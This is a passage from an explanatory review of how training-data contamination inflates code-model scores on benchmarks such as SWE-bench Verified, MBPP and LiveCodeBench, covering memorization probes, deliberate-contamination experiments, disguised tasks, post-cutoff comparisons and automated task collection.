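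The result depends heavily on the chance rate. Wu and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, which is more repetitive. At 0.2, six hits out of 20 give p ≈ 0.20, which is too high to count as evidence of memorization. The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. Passages from one project are only roughly independent, so the program removes near-duplicates first.

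In the second step, which does not involve the model, the program finds the code that corresponds to the patch in the project as it stood at the training cutoff, and measures how similar the two are. If the comparison is inconclusive, the program puts that later code into the unrepaired version and runs the task's tests. If the tests pass, the project still contained the fix in some form at the cutoff.

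To check the method's results against training data, Wu and colleagues tested it on three open models that they say were trained on The Stack v2. They report an AUC of around 0.9 across six benchmarks. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated task above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four older methods that use a model's word probabilities scored close to 0.5.

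### What happened to scores after filtering

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to published results on SWE-bench Verified. The first step flagged every project for every closed model, which is unsurprising for such popular software. The second step alone therefore determined which tasks remained. It kept those whose fix was no longer recognizable in the project's code at the cutoff, usually 130 to 175 of the 500.

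The ten best systems all did worse on the remaining tasks. The fall was largest on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, where every system's success rate dropped by at least a fifth. The leading system solved 19 of the original 42 such tasks (45%) and 9 of the remaining 25 (36%). With so few tasks, one more success among the 25 would have cut the relative fall from 20% to 12%.

Across all tasks, the fall was over 40% for GPT-4, released in 2023, 5% for the best system of 2025, and between 9% and 15% for other 2025 models. The researchers take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory.

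However, the remaining tasks are also harder. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the tasks that remained for most of the 2025 models, while the share of tasks under 15 minutes fell from 39% to 33%. To correct for this, we can weight a system's success rate on the remaining tasks in each time band by that band's share of the full benchmark. The last column of the table shows the result, calculated from the study's published counts.

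| Model, with its best published system | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Relative fall | Relative fall, same mix of time bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 (February 2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 15% | 10% |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10% | 6% |

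The correction removes about a fifth of the fall for the older models and up to two-thirds for the newer ones. The time bands are broad, so some difference in difficulty probably remains. For example, developers may be more likely to later rewrite fixes in complicated code, where bugs would also be harder for a model to fix.

A remaining difference in difficulty could also produce much of the trend over time. If the tasks left after filtering are somewhat harder, a weak model's score might fall from 20% to 10%, a relative fall of half, while a strong model's score falls from 80% to 75%, a relative fall of about 6%. The filtered scores are therefore consistent with a large effect of memory in 2023 and a small one in 2025, but they don't establish either.

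### How companies screen their own scores

AI companies can see their own training data and have started to check for memorization before they publish scores. According to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, memorization screens flagged some SWE-bench problems, and the model's lead over its predecessor held when those problems were excluded. The post objects that Anthropic published neither the list of flagged problems nor the score without them, so readers could not fairly compare the model's 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro with the 58.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

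*Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a chart of SWE-bench scores under stricter and looser memorization filters. On three versions of the benchmark, the model kept a substantial lead over the older model across the whole range of filters. This is more convincing than a result at a single cutoff, which the company could have picked to suit its model. But it supports only the claim that the new model is better than the old one. Anthropic also left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it could not estimate how much contamination had affected the score.

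Another way to screen is to withhold what a model would need to solve a task without having memorized the answer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview without search tools or time to think, and the model still answered 24.0% correctly. Some of these answers were long and showed deduction, so the company considers the share from short replies alone, 15.1%, a better upper limit on memorization. The file-naming test applies the same principle to code.

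Makers of new benchmarks have also begun to check for memorized solutions. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' successful solutions with the reference patches for its refactoring tasks, in which a model reorganizes code without changing what it does. The researchers divided the number of added lines that two patches share by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that the models wrote their solutions independently, but concede that this does not rule out contamination.

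The figures are less reassuring than they look. If two patches are equally long, a value of 0.51 means they share about two-thirds of their lines. A few exact copies could also go unnoticed in an average. However, refactoring often moves existing code, so even solutions that weren't memorized will share lines with the reference. The comparison would detect little beyond a model that reproduces every patch from memory.

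Companies disagree about what to do with a contaminated benchmark. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) still includes them.

### Recalling an answer and using it

A model that can recite a patch under questioning may not use it when solving the task. Solving starts from an issue and a codebase, without the benchmark's identifier or repeated requests to remember. The model also has to put what it remembers in the right place. GPT-5.2's example in the OpenAI study is a fix to Django's login code, which stops a pointless database query when no username is given. From part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 recalled the two added lines exactly:

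```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

But it put them at the top of the function. The real fix puts them after the code has looked for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version could turn away users who log in with an email address.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in full attempts. They identified 30 tasks that the ten best systems consistently failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of these tasks, the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place. One of these tasks required a single-line change to a Django function that returns a time zone's name, but a system edited a different function in another file.

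Evidence that a model used its memory has to come from its attempt at the task. OpenAI found such evidence after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. For example, the model mentioned the `edit_only` parameter. If a test requires a name that appears nowhere in the issue or the code, a model that supplies it has probably seen the answer.

Failure to recall a patch is weak evidence that the model never saw it. A different question might have brought it out, and strict matching can miss a correct answer. Ramos and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 3.1 predicted the right code but added a line break in the middle, so their program counted a mismatch. Results also change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 4.5 had recited code from the astropy task, which was one of Song's nine tasks, but Opus 4.6 produced five different solutions to it. Song counts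 the earlier label as a false alarm, but the newer model may have seen the same code and not reproduced it.

These probes are therefore most useful for rejecting tasks. A task should be dropped if a model reproduces its patch with details that it could not have guessed. If the model reproduces nothing, the date of the fix and whether anyone has published it are better guides to contamination.

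## Experiments that measure how much contamination raises scores

Researchers have tried two ways of measuring how many points contamination adds to a score. Some deliberately train a model on benchmark tasks and compare it with a model that was not trained on them. Others alter the tasks so that having memorized the originals helps less, then measure how far the score falls. Training experiments give a clean comparison, but most use small models and artificial amounts of contamination. Altering the tasks also works with closed models, but it can make them harder, which could lower the score even without contamination.

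### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MBPP tasks and tested it on both halves. They trained one version on exact copies of the tasks and another on semantic duplicates. To make the duplicates, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write five paraphrases of each task and five different Python solutions, which had to pass the task's tests. They used HumanEval as a control to check whether the model had simply become better at writing short functions.

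| Training material | MBPP, tasks in the training half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

All gains here are relative to the original model's score of 46.4% on MBPP. Training on exact copies of test tasks added 16.6 points on the copied tasks and 2.4 on the others. Training on semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the duplicated tasks and 7.2 on the others. Training on similar code that did not duplicate any task made little difference, so practice on related topics does not explain the gains.

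The 7.2-point gain could be due to chance. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so if we treat two such scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.8 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gain of 16.6 points. Olmo 3's training data already held semantic duplicates of every MBPP task, so the experiment measures the effect of additional exposure on an already contaminated model.

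### Shallow generalization and private test halves

Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean gains that extend to unseen tasks from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their clearest example uses 250 long murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After the model was trained on half of the mysteries, or on new stories with the same underlying logic, its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Its accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed between 28% and 30%. TrueDetective is a weak control, however, because guessing would score about 24%, and a model that can barely do a test may not show an improvement on it.

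The MBPP results do not fit this pattern. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on either half of MBPP. The model may have learned something general about writing short functions, perhaps because it had five solutions to compare for each task and reasoning written by Claude. For code, the experiment shows that gains can spread to unseen tasks, but it does not show that they are limited to tasks from the same benchmark.

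Because of shallow generalization, benchmark makers who publish half of their tasks and keep the other half private cannot conclude from a small gap between the two scores that leaks of the public half have not inflated the results. In the MuSR experiment, a model trained on one half did equally well on the other, so comparing the scores would not have revealed the contamination. On MBPP, the comparison would have caught exact copies, which left a gap of 14 points, but not semantic duplicates, which left a gap of 1.5. A private half protects against recall of particular answers, but it gives much less protection if both halves have the same format and the same kind of problem, because training on the public tasks then also raises scores on the private ones.

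Spiesberger and colleagues concede that developers may want to train models on every common kind of task, and that such models could be useful even if their generalization is largely shallow. They recommend publishing the main score alongside a score on a related benchmark on which the model does well above chance.

The researchers also tested a more realistic level of contamination. From their search of the training data, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP task. So they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than they did after clean training.

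This result comes from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark rather than a code benchmark. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the training data, so they based the dose on the duplicate rate for MBPP. That rate is unusually high because MBPP's tasks are so generic, and duplicates of the harder CodeForces tasks were much rarer. For Olmo 3, part of the 11-point gap arose because the clean model got worse in the later passes. Halfway through, there was no difference on the unseen mysteries.

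### Contamination that later training hides and restores

Benchmark tasks usually appear in the middle of a very large training run, long before the model is tested. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) imitated this with small Qwen and Gemma models in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They placed five copies of the MBPP test tasks among the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token run, and trained a control version of each model on the same data without the copies.

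The contaminated models' scores jumped after the exposure, then fell until almost no difference remained. The researchers next gave both twins the same clean training on similar exercises, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. After this training, the contaminated models led by more than two points. Training on worked solutions produced an advantage only on MBPP, while reinforcement learning also produced a smaller one on HumanEval. A developer who checks for inflated scores only before this last stage of training could therefore miss the contamination. The two-point gap is tentative because the error margins do not account for random variation between training runs.

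*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) compared LLaMA and StarCoder models with and without exposure to tasks paired with their answers. Exposure raised code-generation scores by a relative 5.6% to 21.8%, while smaller pretrained models showed no significant gain. But these scores measure how closely a program resembles the reference solution, so a contaminated model could score higher by copying that solution more closely, without writing more programs that work.

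### SchrodingerRepo: the same bug in unfamiliar code

Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, but they can change what it sees during the test. After probing models for memories of SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a tool that presents the same bug in code that looks unfamiliar. It makes four changes:

- A language model rewrites the issue in other words, and another checks that the new version still contains everything the task requires.
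- The tool renames the project's own files, classes, functions and variables. QuerySet, a class in Django, becomes LedgerSuite, for example, and Query becomes Ledger in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
- The tool shuffles functions and classes within a file, as far as it can without breaking the code.
- A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it works differently but behaves the same, bug included.

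The renaming changes only the text shown to the model. When the model uses a new name in a command, the tool restores the original name before running the command. The shuffling and rewriting change the files themselves, but only the parts that the gold patch touches, to limit the cost. The researchers then ran the project's tests on the altered code. The pass-to-pass tests still had to pass, to show that the software worked, and the fail-to-pass tests still had to fail, to show that the bug was still there. Reviewers also checked 100 random examples of each type of change and confirmed that the task was the same. Every task ran in three versions with different random changes.

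| Model | Original code | Renaming only | All four changes | Total fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not run | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewriting the issue lowered them by at most two points, and the changes to the order and form of the code lowered them by between 0.8 and 3.4 points each. Gemini's drop is not comparable with the others because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. All four models also score well below the top result on SWE-bench Verified, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, gives as 97.0% in September 2026. Stronger models may be less affected by strange names.

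Misleading names could explain these falls without any memorization. QuerySet is a sensible name for a set of database queries and LedgerSuite is not, so the renamed code would be harder to follow even for someone who had never seen Django. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model, taken from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues.

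| GPT-5.4-mini | Original code | All four changes | Change in score | Change in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 older tasks | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points | +76% |
| SWE-rebench, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 | +8% |

The newer tasks serve as a control because there is no solution to remember. If rewriting made tasks harder in general, the score should have fallen there too. It did not, so the researchers attribute the 11.2-point fall on SWE-bench Verified to lost familiarity. None of the other rewriting experiments described here has such a comparison.

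But there are too few newer tasks to settle the question. The model solved only 19 of the 110 (17.3%). On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise removed about a quarter of the model's successes. A quarter of 19 is four or five tasks, and ordinary variation between attempts could easily hide a loss that small. The comparison also covers only one model. A few hundred new tasks, easy enough for the model to solve half of them, would give a much better test.

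The fall may also have causes other than contamination. A model that knows Django well can navigate its code without having seen the fix for a particular bug, and renaming takes away that advantage too. Chen and colleagues found the same effect on SWE-QA, a set of questions about how projects work, where there is no patch to recall. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, though DeepSeek's hardly changed. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether SWE-bench answers leaked, but not very much to a company with private code, because the model will know neither its bugs nor its class names.

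The number of steps is not good evidence of memory either, because it also rose on the newer tasks. Unfamiliar names make anyone search more. In one Django task, a model needed 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, but submitted the same patch both times. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models that the researchers analyzed in detail spent more than 80% of their additional steps finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it. But the number of steps rose much more on the older tasks, which suggests that familiarity had saved the model work.

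### Other ways of rewriting tasks

In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) used a language model to give HumanEval and MBPP tasks a new story while keeping the algorithm. For instance, a task to split a string into words became a request from a recommendation system developer who needs to break up users' posts. When they deliberately contaminated Llama 3.2 1B by fine-tuning it on benchmark tasks, its pass@3 on the original wording rose from 22% to 82%. On the rewritten tasks it fell from 17% to 13%, so what the model had memorized did not help once the story changed.

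The researchers then looked for the same pattern in about fifteen models that they had not contaminated. For most models, scores on the original and rewritten tasks fell close to a straight line, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on the originals than the line predicted. This is a reason to suspect contamination but doesn't prove it, because with that many models, chance alone would put about one outside a 95% range. However, this model was the outlier on both benchmarks.

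In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed how benchmark programs were written but not what they did. They renamed variables, replaced numbers with calculations (5 became 7 − 2), swapped one kind of loop for another and added conditions that are always true. CRUXEval, one of the benchmarks they used, asks a model to predict the output of a short function, so it tests reading code more than writing it. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made SWE-bench Verified projects harder to navigate by routing imports through a chain of four extra files, placing decoys next to the file that needs fixing and moving constants into separate data files.

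*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment with MaxxBench, a set of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE with altered requirements or starting code. A changed requirement can be as small as a rule that filenames must be lowercase. The table gives one result from each kind of rewriting.

| Experiment | Change to the tasks | Model | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
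| Chen, Pusarla and Ray | new story, same algorithm | Llama 3.1 8B (pass@3) | 48% | 39% |
| Guan and colleagues | variables renamed | DeepSeek V3 | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| Guan and colleagues | numbers replaced with sums | DeepSeek V3 | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| Li and colleagues | information spread over more files | average of eight models | 66.8% | 49.8% |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | altered requirements or starting code | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

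These falls don't measure the share of the score that came from memory, because changing the programs can also make the tasks harder or change which tasks are counted. In Guan and colleagues' results, renaming every variable disguised a memorized program well, yet it lowered the CRUXEval scores of seven of the ten models by only one to three points. Replacing numbers with sums left the program easy to recognize but added arithmetic, and it lowered the scores of five models by about 19 points and those of the other five by between 9 and 25. Some of this fall also comes from a change in the set of tasks. Only 455 of the 800 programs contained a suitable number, and the researchers compared the score on those with the original score on all 800.

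Li and colleagues intended their changes to require more reading, and the models opened an average of 13 files per task instead of 5. They attribute the fall in scores to the models' weakness in connecting information across files. But they tested no tasks newer than the models, so there is no way to tell how much of the 17-point fall was due to memorization. The MaxxBench comparison has the same limitation.

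Rewriting is more informative when it changes the correct answer, because a model that relies on memory will then give the old one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, altered one piece of logic in each task of MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests) and BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, and kept the wording as close to the original as possible. Four programmers judged that 91% of the MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the BigCodeBench tasks were as difficult as before, and the rest were about equally often easier and harder. The researchers combined two measurements into an index:

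index = S × (1 − A_new / A_old),

where A_old and A_new are the scores on the original and altered tasks, and S is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's answers to the altered tasks and the old reference solutions. If a model's score falls from 80% to 60% and S is 0.6, the index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the score doesn't fall, the index is zero, however similar the answers are.

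On MBPP+, the index fell from 0.07 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to zero for the largest, so the large model adapted to the new requirements. On BigCodeBench, the index stayed above zero even for the largest model. Fine-tuning on other BigCodeBench tasks could raise both a model's score on the original tasks and its index. The researchers stress that a high index does not prove that the model saw the task in training. A careless reader might also overlook a small change and solve the more common problem.

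Added difficulty is a less plausible explanation when a model states a rule that appears only in the hidden tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated such rules from Terminal-Bench in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule, which cannot be explained by added difficulty.

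### Why the estimates differ

The size of the effect depends first on how much the model was exposed to the benchmark and how recently. Llama 3.2 1B gained 60 points because it trained on the benchmark immediately before the test. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had processed another 23 billion tokens since exposure, and their gains had almost vanished before further training restored some of them. Commercial models are probably somewhere in between, but outsiders don't know how much exposure they had or when.

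The gain also depends on how many tasks the model could solve anyway. If a share L of the tasks has leaked, and the model could have solved a share p of those unaided, recalling the solutions adds at most L × (1 − p) to its score. If every task has leaked, a model that could solve 20% unaided can gain up to 80 percentage points, while one that could solve 95% can gain at most five. For the same reason, contamination probably raises scores more on hard tasks. Wu and colleagues found that removing tasks they judged contaminated lowered the success rates of leading systems by up to a relative 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, compared with at most 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified. They attribute the larger drop partly to harder tasks and partly to weaker models. On both benchmarks, though, the remaining tasks may be harder than those removed.

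Adjustments for contamination can be very wrong if they ignore that a model might have solved some leaked tasks anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval's tasks word for word, with their reference solutions, although they were not in its input. Counting every leaked task as a failure cuts its score from 100% to 3.7%, which is only a lower bound on what it would have scored without the leak. If the model could have solved 80% of the leaked tasks unaided, the leak added about 0.96 × 0.2, or 19 percentage points.

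Each way of disguising tasks removes something different: the wording of a task, the names in a project, or information that any programmer would use. So there is no standard number of points to subtract from a contaminated score. A benchmark maker who rewrites old tasks also needs to rewrite a good number of new ones in the same way, to measure how much harder the rewriting makes a task.

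## Comparing tasks from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have learned a solution in training if nobody had published it before the training data ended. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does markedly worse on newer tasks that are no harder, it probably saw some of the older tasks or their solutions in training. This comparison works on closed models and leaves the tasks unaltered, so it avoids the main weakness of the rewriting experiments. Chen and colleagues also used new tasks, as a control for their disguised code. But the comparison requires a reliable cutoff date and evidence that difficulty stayed the same, and researchers often have neither.

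### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. These sites regularly hold new contests, so each problem has an exact publication date. The researchers collected 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. For each model, they could then count only the problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer had not published a cutoff.

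DeepSeek-Base-33B, released in September 2023, had the largest drop. Its pass@1 on LeetCode problems fell from about 60% for those published in May to about 0% for those published in September. The September problems do not seem to have been much harder, since GPT-4-Turbo, whose April 2023 cutoff came before all of the problems, showed no drastic change over the same months. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable, which makes sense if its training data included many LeetCode problems but few from AtCoder.

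A problem published before a model's training cutoff may not be in its training data. Claude 3's cutoff was August 2023, but its scores did not drop noticeably on problems published after that.

Researchers still used LiveCodeBench in 2026, but fewer of its problems were published after newer models' training cutoffs. Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on version 6 of the benchmark. The later of the two models' cutoffs was January 2025, so they kept only the 80 problems published after March 2025. Gemini 3 Flash solved more than 90% of the 18 easy problems with every method tested, so only the other 62 could do much to separate strong models.

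### Collecting new repository tasks automatically

Two projects apply the same idea to bug fixing in whole codebases. Preparing such tasks used to take a lot of manual work, because someone had to install each codebase and get its tests to run. Both projects now use language models to do this.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. They selected 2,609 popular Python repositories and largely followed SWE-bench's method to find suitable issues. For each issue, an AI agent reads the project's setup instructions, installs the software and keeps trying until the tests run. It can install only package versions that existed at the time, because newer ones often break old code. As in SWE-bench, a program then checks the tests against the gold patch, but it runs this check several times and drops the task if the results vary. The first release had 1,319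 tasks from 93 repositories, based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025, and the researchers planned to add more every month.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. Simple filters, such as requiring a change to the tests, left about 153,400. A language model wrote up to three sets of installation instructions for each candidate and corrected them using error messages. This produced 21,336 working tasks, and the researchers chose 294 of them for a benchmark. They run every model themselves, five times, with the same harness and instructions.

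The project's public leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), used 47 new tasks for November 2025 and 57 for February 2026. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the project then switched to larger batches, beginning with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. Andriushchenko (2026) reports in *SWE-rebench leaderboard* that the collection had 860 tasks by June. On the February tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and GLM-5 with 62.8%. The top ten were within 5.3 points of each other, or about three tasks.

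Both teams found that models scored lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 21.3% on the new tasks and 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Both teams suggest that familiarity with the older benchmark may have raised its scores, but the new tasks also come from different projects, and nobody removed vague issues from them by hand, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that vague issues left in by their automatic process can lower scores.

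Some of the new tasks were also not new to the models. The issues in SWE-bench-Live are spread fairly evenly from January 2024 onward, and the best model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, so most of the issues were older than the model.

### Changes in difficulty

Badertdinov and colleagues also compared tasks from two periods within SWE-rebench, so differences between benchmarks don't affect the comparison. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was the only model whose score clearly fell between the periods. The other four models in the table came out in 2024, before any of these tasks existed.

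| Model | Tasks from January 2025 | Tasks from March–April 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |

The older models cannot have seen either set, so their scores show whether the tasks became easier or harder. All four rose slightly. To correct GPT-4.1's result for this, we can subtract the older models' average change:

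effect = (S_old − S_new) − (C_old − C_new),

where S is the score of the model under suspicion on the older and newer tasks, and C is the average score of the control models. This gives (31.1 − 26.7) − (9.6 − 11.4) = 6.2 points, more than the 4.4 points that GPT-4.1 actually lost.

This is still weak evidence of contamination. The published pass@5 scores are consistent with 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second. With so few tasks, the difference between GPT-4.1's two scores has a standard error of up to about 6 points. The paper's error margins, of about one point, cover only the variation between repeated runs. The control models are also much weaker than GPT-4.1. If the later set had more very easy tasks and more very hard ones, weak models could improve while a strong one got worse. The best control is an older model that scores about as well as the model being tested for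 contamination.

For the result to suggest contamination, GPT-4.1's training data must also have ended between the two periods. If the data ended before January 2025, it included neither set, and the fall has some other cause.

### Uncertain cutoff dates

Developers don't always publish a training cutoff, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Jain and colleagues used the release date. For models without a published cutoff, Wu and colleagues assumed a cutoff three months before release. The gap can be much longer. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, came out in December 2025, eleven months after the cutoff Silva and Perera give for it.

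Even when the gap is long, the developer may have added newer material in the later stages of training, because a published cutoff may describe only pretraining. Recent bug fixes are well suited to reinforcement learning. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks mainly as training material, and these include the 294 benchmark tasks.

The release date is therefore the safer dividing line. The SWE-rebench leaderboard marks a score as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release, but this rule also casts doubt on many tasks that the model never saw.

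Even a task from after the model's release is safe only if the model cannot look up the answer during the test. The developers' fix is already on GitHub by the time anyone turns it into a task. The SWE-rebench team therefore switches off web search in Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents. A third, Junie, has no such setting, so the team checked by hand that it had not relied on searches beyond the project's GitHub repository.

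### Old code in new repositories

Wu and colleagues used RepoBench to check whether new repositories really contain new code. In this benchmark, a model has to predict a line of code that depends on another file in the project. The latest version has 5,054 questions from 580 repositories created between October and December 2023, dates chosen to fall after most models' cutoffs. The researchers ran the first step of BenchChecker, which tests whether a model was trained on a project.

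The paper reports strong signs of memorization in about 15% of the repositories. The exact counts, out of 580, are 78 for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o, or 12–14%. At the paper's 5% threshold, up to 29 of the 580 could be false alarms, so the true share may be below 10%.

Some repositories may be older than the model's real cutoff. Wu and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal, but Jain and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as November 2023, after the first of these repositories appeared. CodeLlama came out in August 2023, before any of them existed, so overlap cannot explain its result, but copied code can. One repository flagged for all three models combines several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. When Wu and colleagues tested their method on other recent repositories, they traced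 about 90% of the apparent false alarms to code copied from older projects.

On RepoBench, models predicted the exact line up to 60% more often in flagged repositories than in the others. Part of this difference may arise because flagged repositories contain more routine code, which is easier to predict.

Copied code matters less for bug fixing than for line completion. A model may be able to complete a line in a repository's old file from memory, but this does not give it the fix for a bug reported last month, unless developers copied that fix from another project. To check for this, anyone using a new task can search older public code for distinctive lines from the gold patch.

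### How a task expires

A new task stays clean only until developers train models on data from after its publication. Suppose someone reports a bug on 15 February 2026 and the project merges the fix five days later. The table shows how the task's status depends on the model and the dividing line the researcher uses.

| Model | Release | Status by release date | Status if the cutoff was three months earlier |
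|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | clean | clean |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | suspect | clean |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | suspect | suspect |

The task was usable for GPT-5.2, but less than three weeks after the bug report it was already in doubt for the next model. The model may not have seen the fix for a "suspect" task. On SWE-rebench's February tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 62.8%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 64.4%, so there is no sign that it had a large advantage.

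A fair comparison needs tasks that are new to every model in it, so any published tasks must be newer than the latest training cutoff among those models. Anyone who wants to compare models over several years has to keep collecting new tasks or use tasks written for the purpose, with unpublished solutions.

### Comparing scores from different months

When a benchmark uses different tasks each month, a change in a model's score may come from the tasks rather than the model. On SWE-rebench, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 57.6% on the December 2025 tasks to 52.5% on the February 2026 tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% in January to 57.4% in February.

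The SWE-rebench team also changed the test rules in February. It dropped worked examples from the instructions, removed the limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began to supply the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call. Any of these changes could have raised Kimi's score, and the published results do not separate their effects from those of easier tasks.

Rerunning a few unchanged models every month under the current rules would help measure the change in difficulty. SWE-rebench instead retires older models regularly, and 63 of the 97 entries on its leaderboard have no score for February. Keeping a few would not cost much. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per task, so five runs on all 57 tasks come to about $320. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would make the best control because its developer cannot change or withdraw it.

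### Limits of automatic quality control

Nobody can check thousands of new tasks by hand at this pace, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to do it, using the labels that developers had given tasks for SWE-bench Verified. They tested the model on 413 labelled examples held back from training.

| What the model judged | Correct answers | Correct answers from always choosing the more common label |
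|---|---|---|
| Whether the issue is clear | 79% | 80% |
| Whether the tests check the fix properly | 67% | 56% |
| Whether the task takes more than an hour | 81% | 76% |

The last column, calculated from the published label counts, shows that the automatic check adds little. It was no more accurate at judging the clarity of issues than giving every task the same label. It did better at judging the tests but was still wrong a third of the time, so a benchmark that relied on it would keep many tasks with faulty graders. The function names that SWE-rebench began to supply in February address one of these faults, where tests reject a valid solution because it uses a different name.

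Automatic installation also affects which projects enter the benchmark. Badertdinov and colleagues' method produced a working setup for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. Projects that need a database, special hardware or an unusual build process are probably more likely to drop out, and many business applications need at least one of these.

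## Expert audits of tasks and graders

A task can be new to a model and still be unfair, because its tests may reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Auditors look for these faults by reading the task's instruction, tests and gold patch, often along with solutions models submitted. Two audits in 2026 changed which benchmarks OpenAI relied on. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and in July it withdrew that recommendation.

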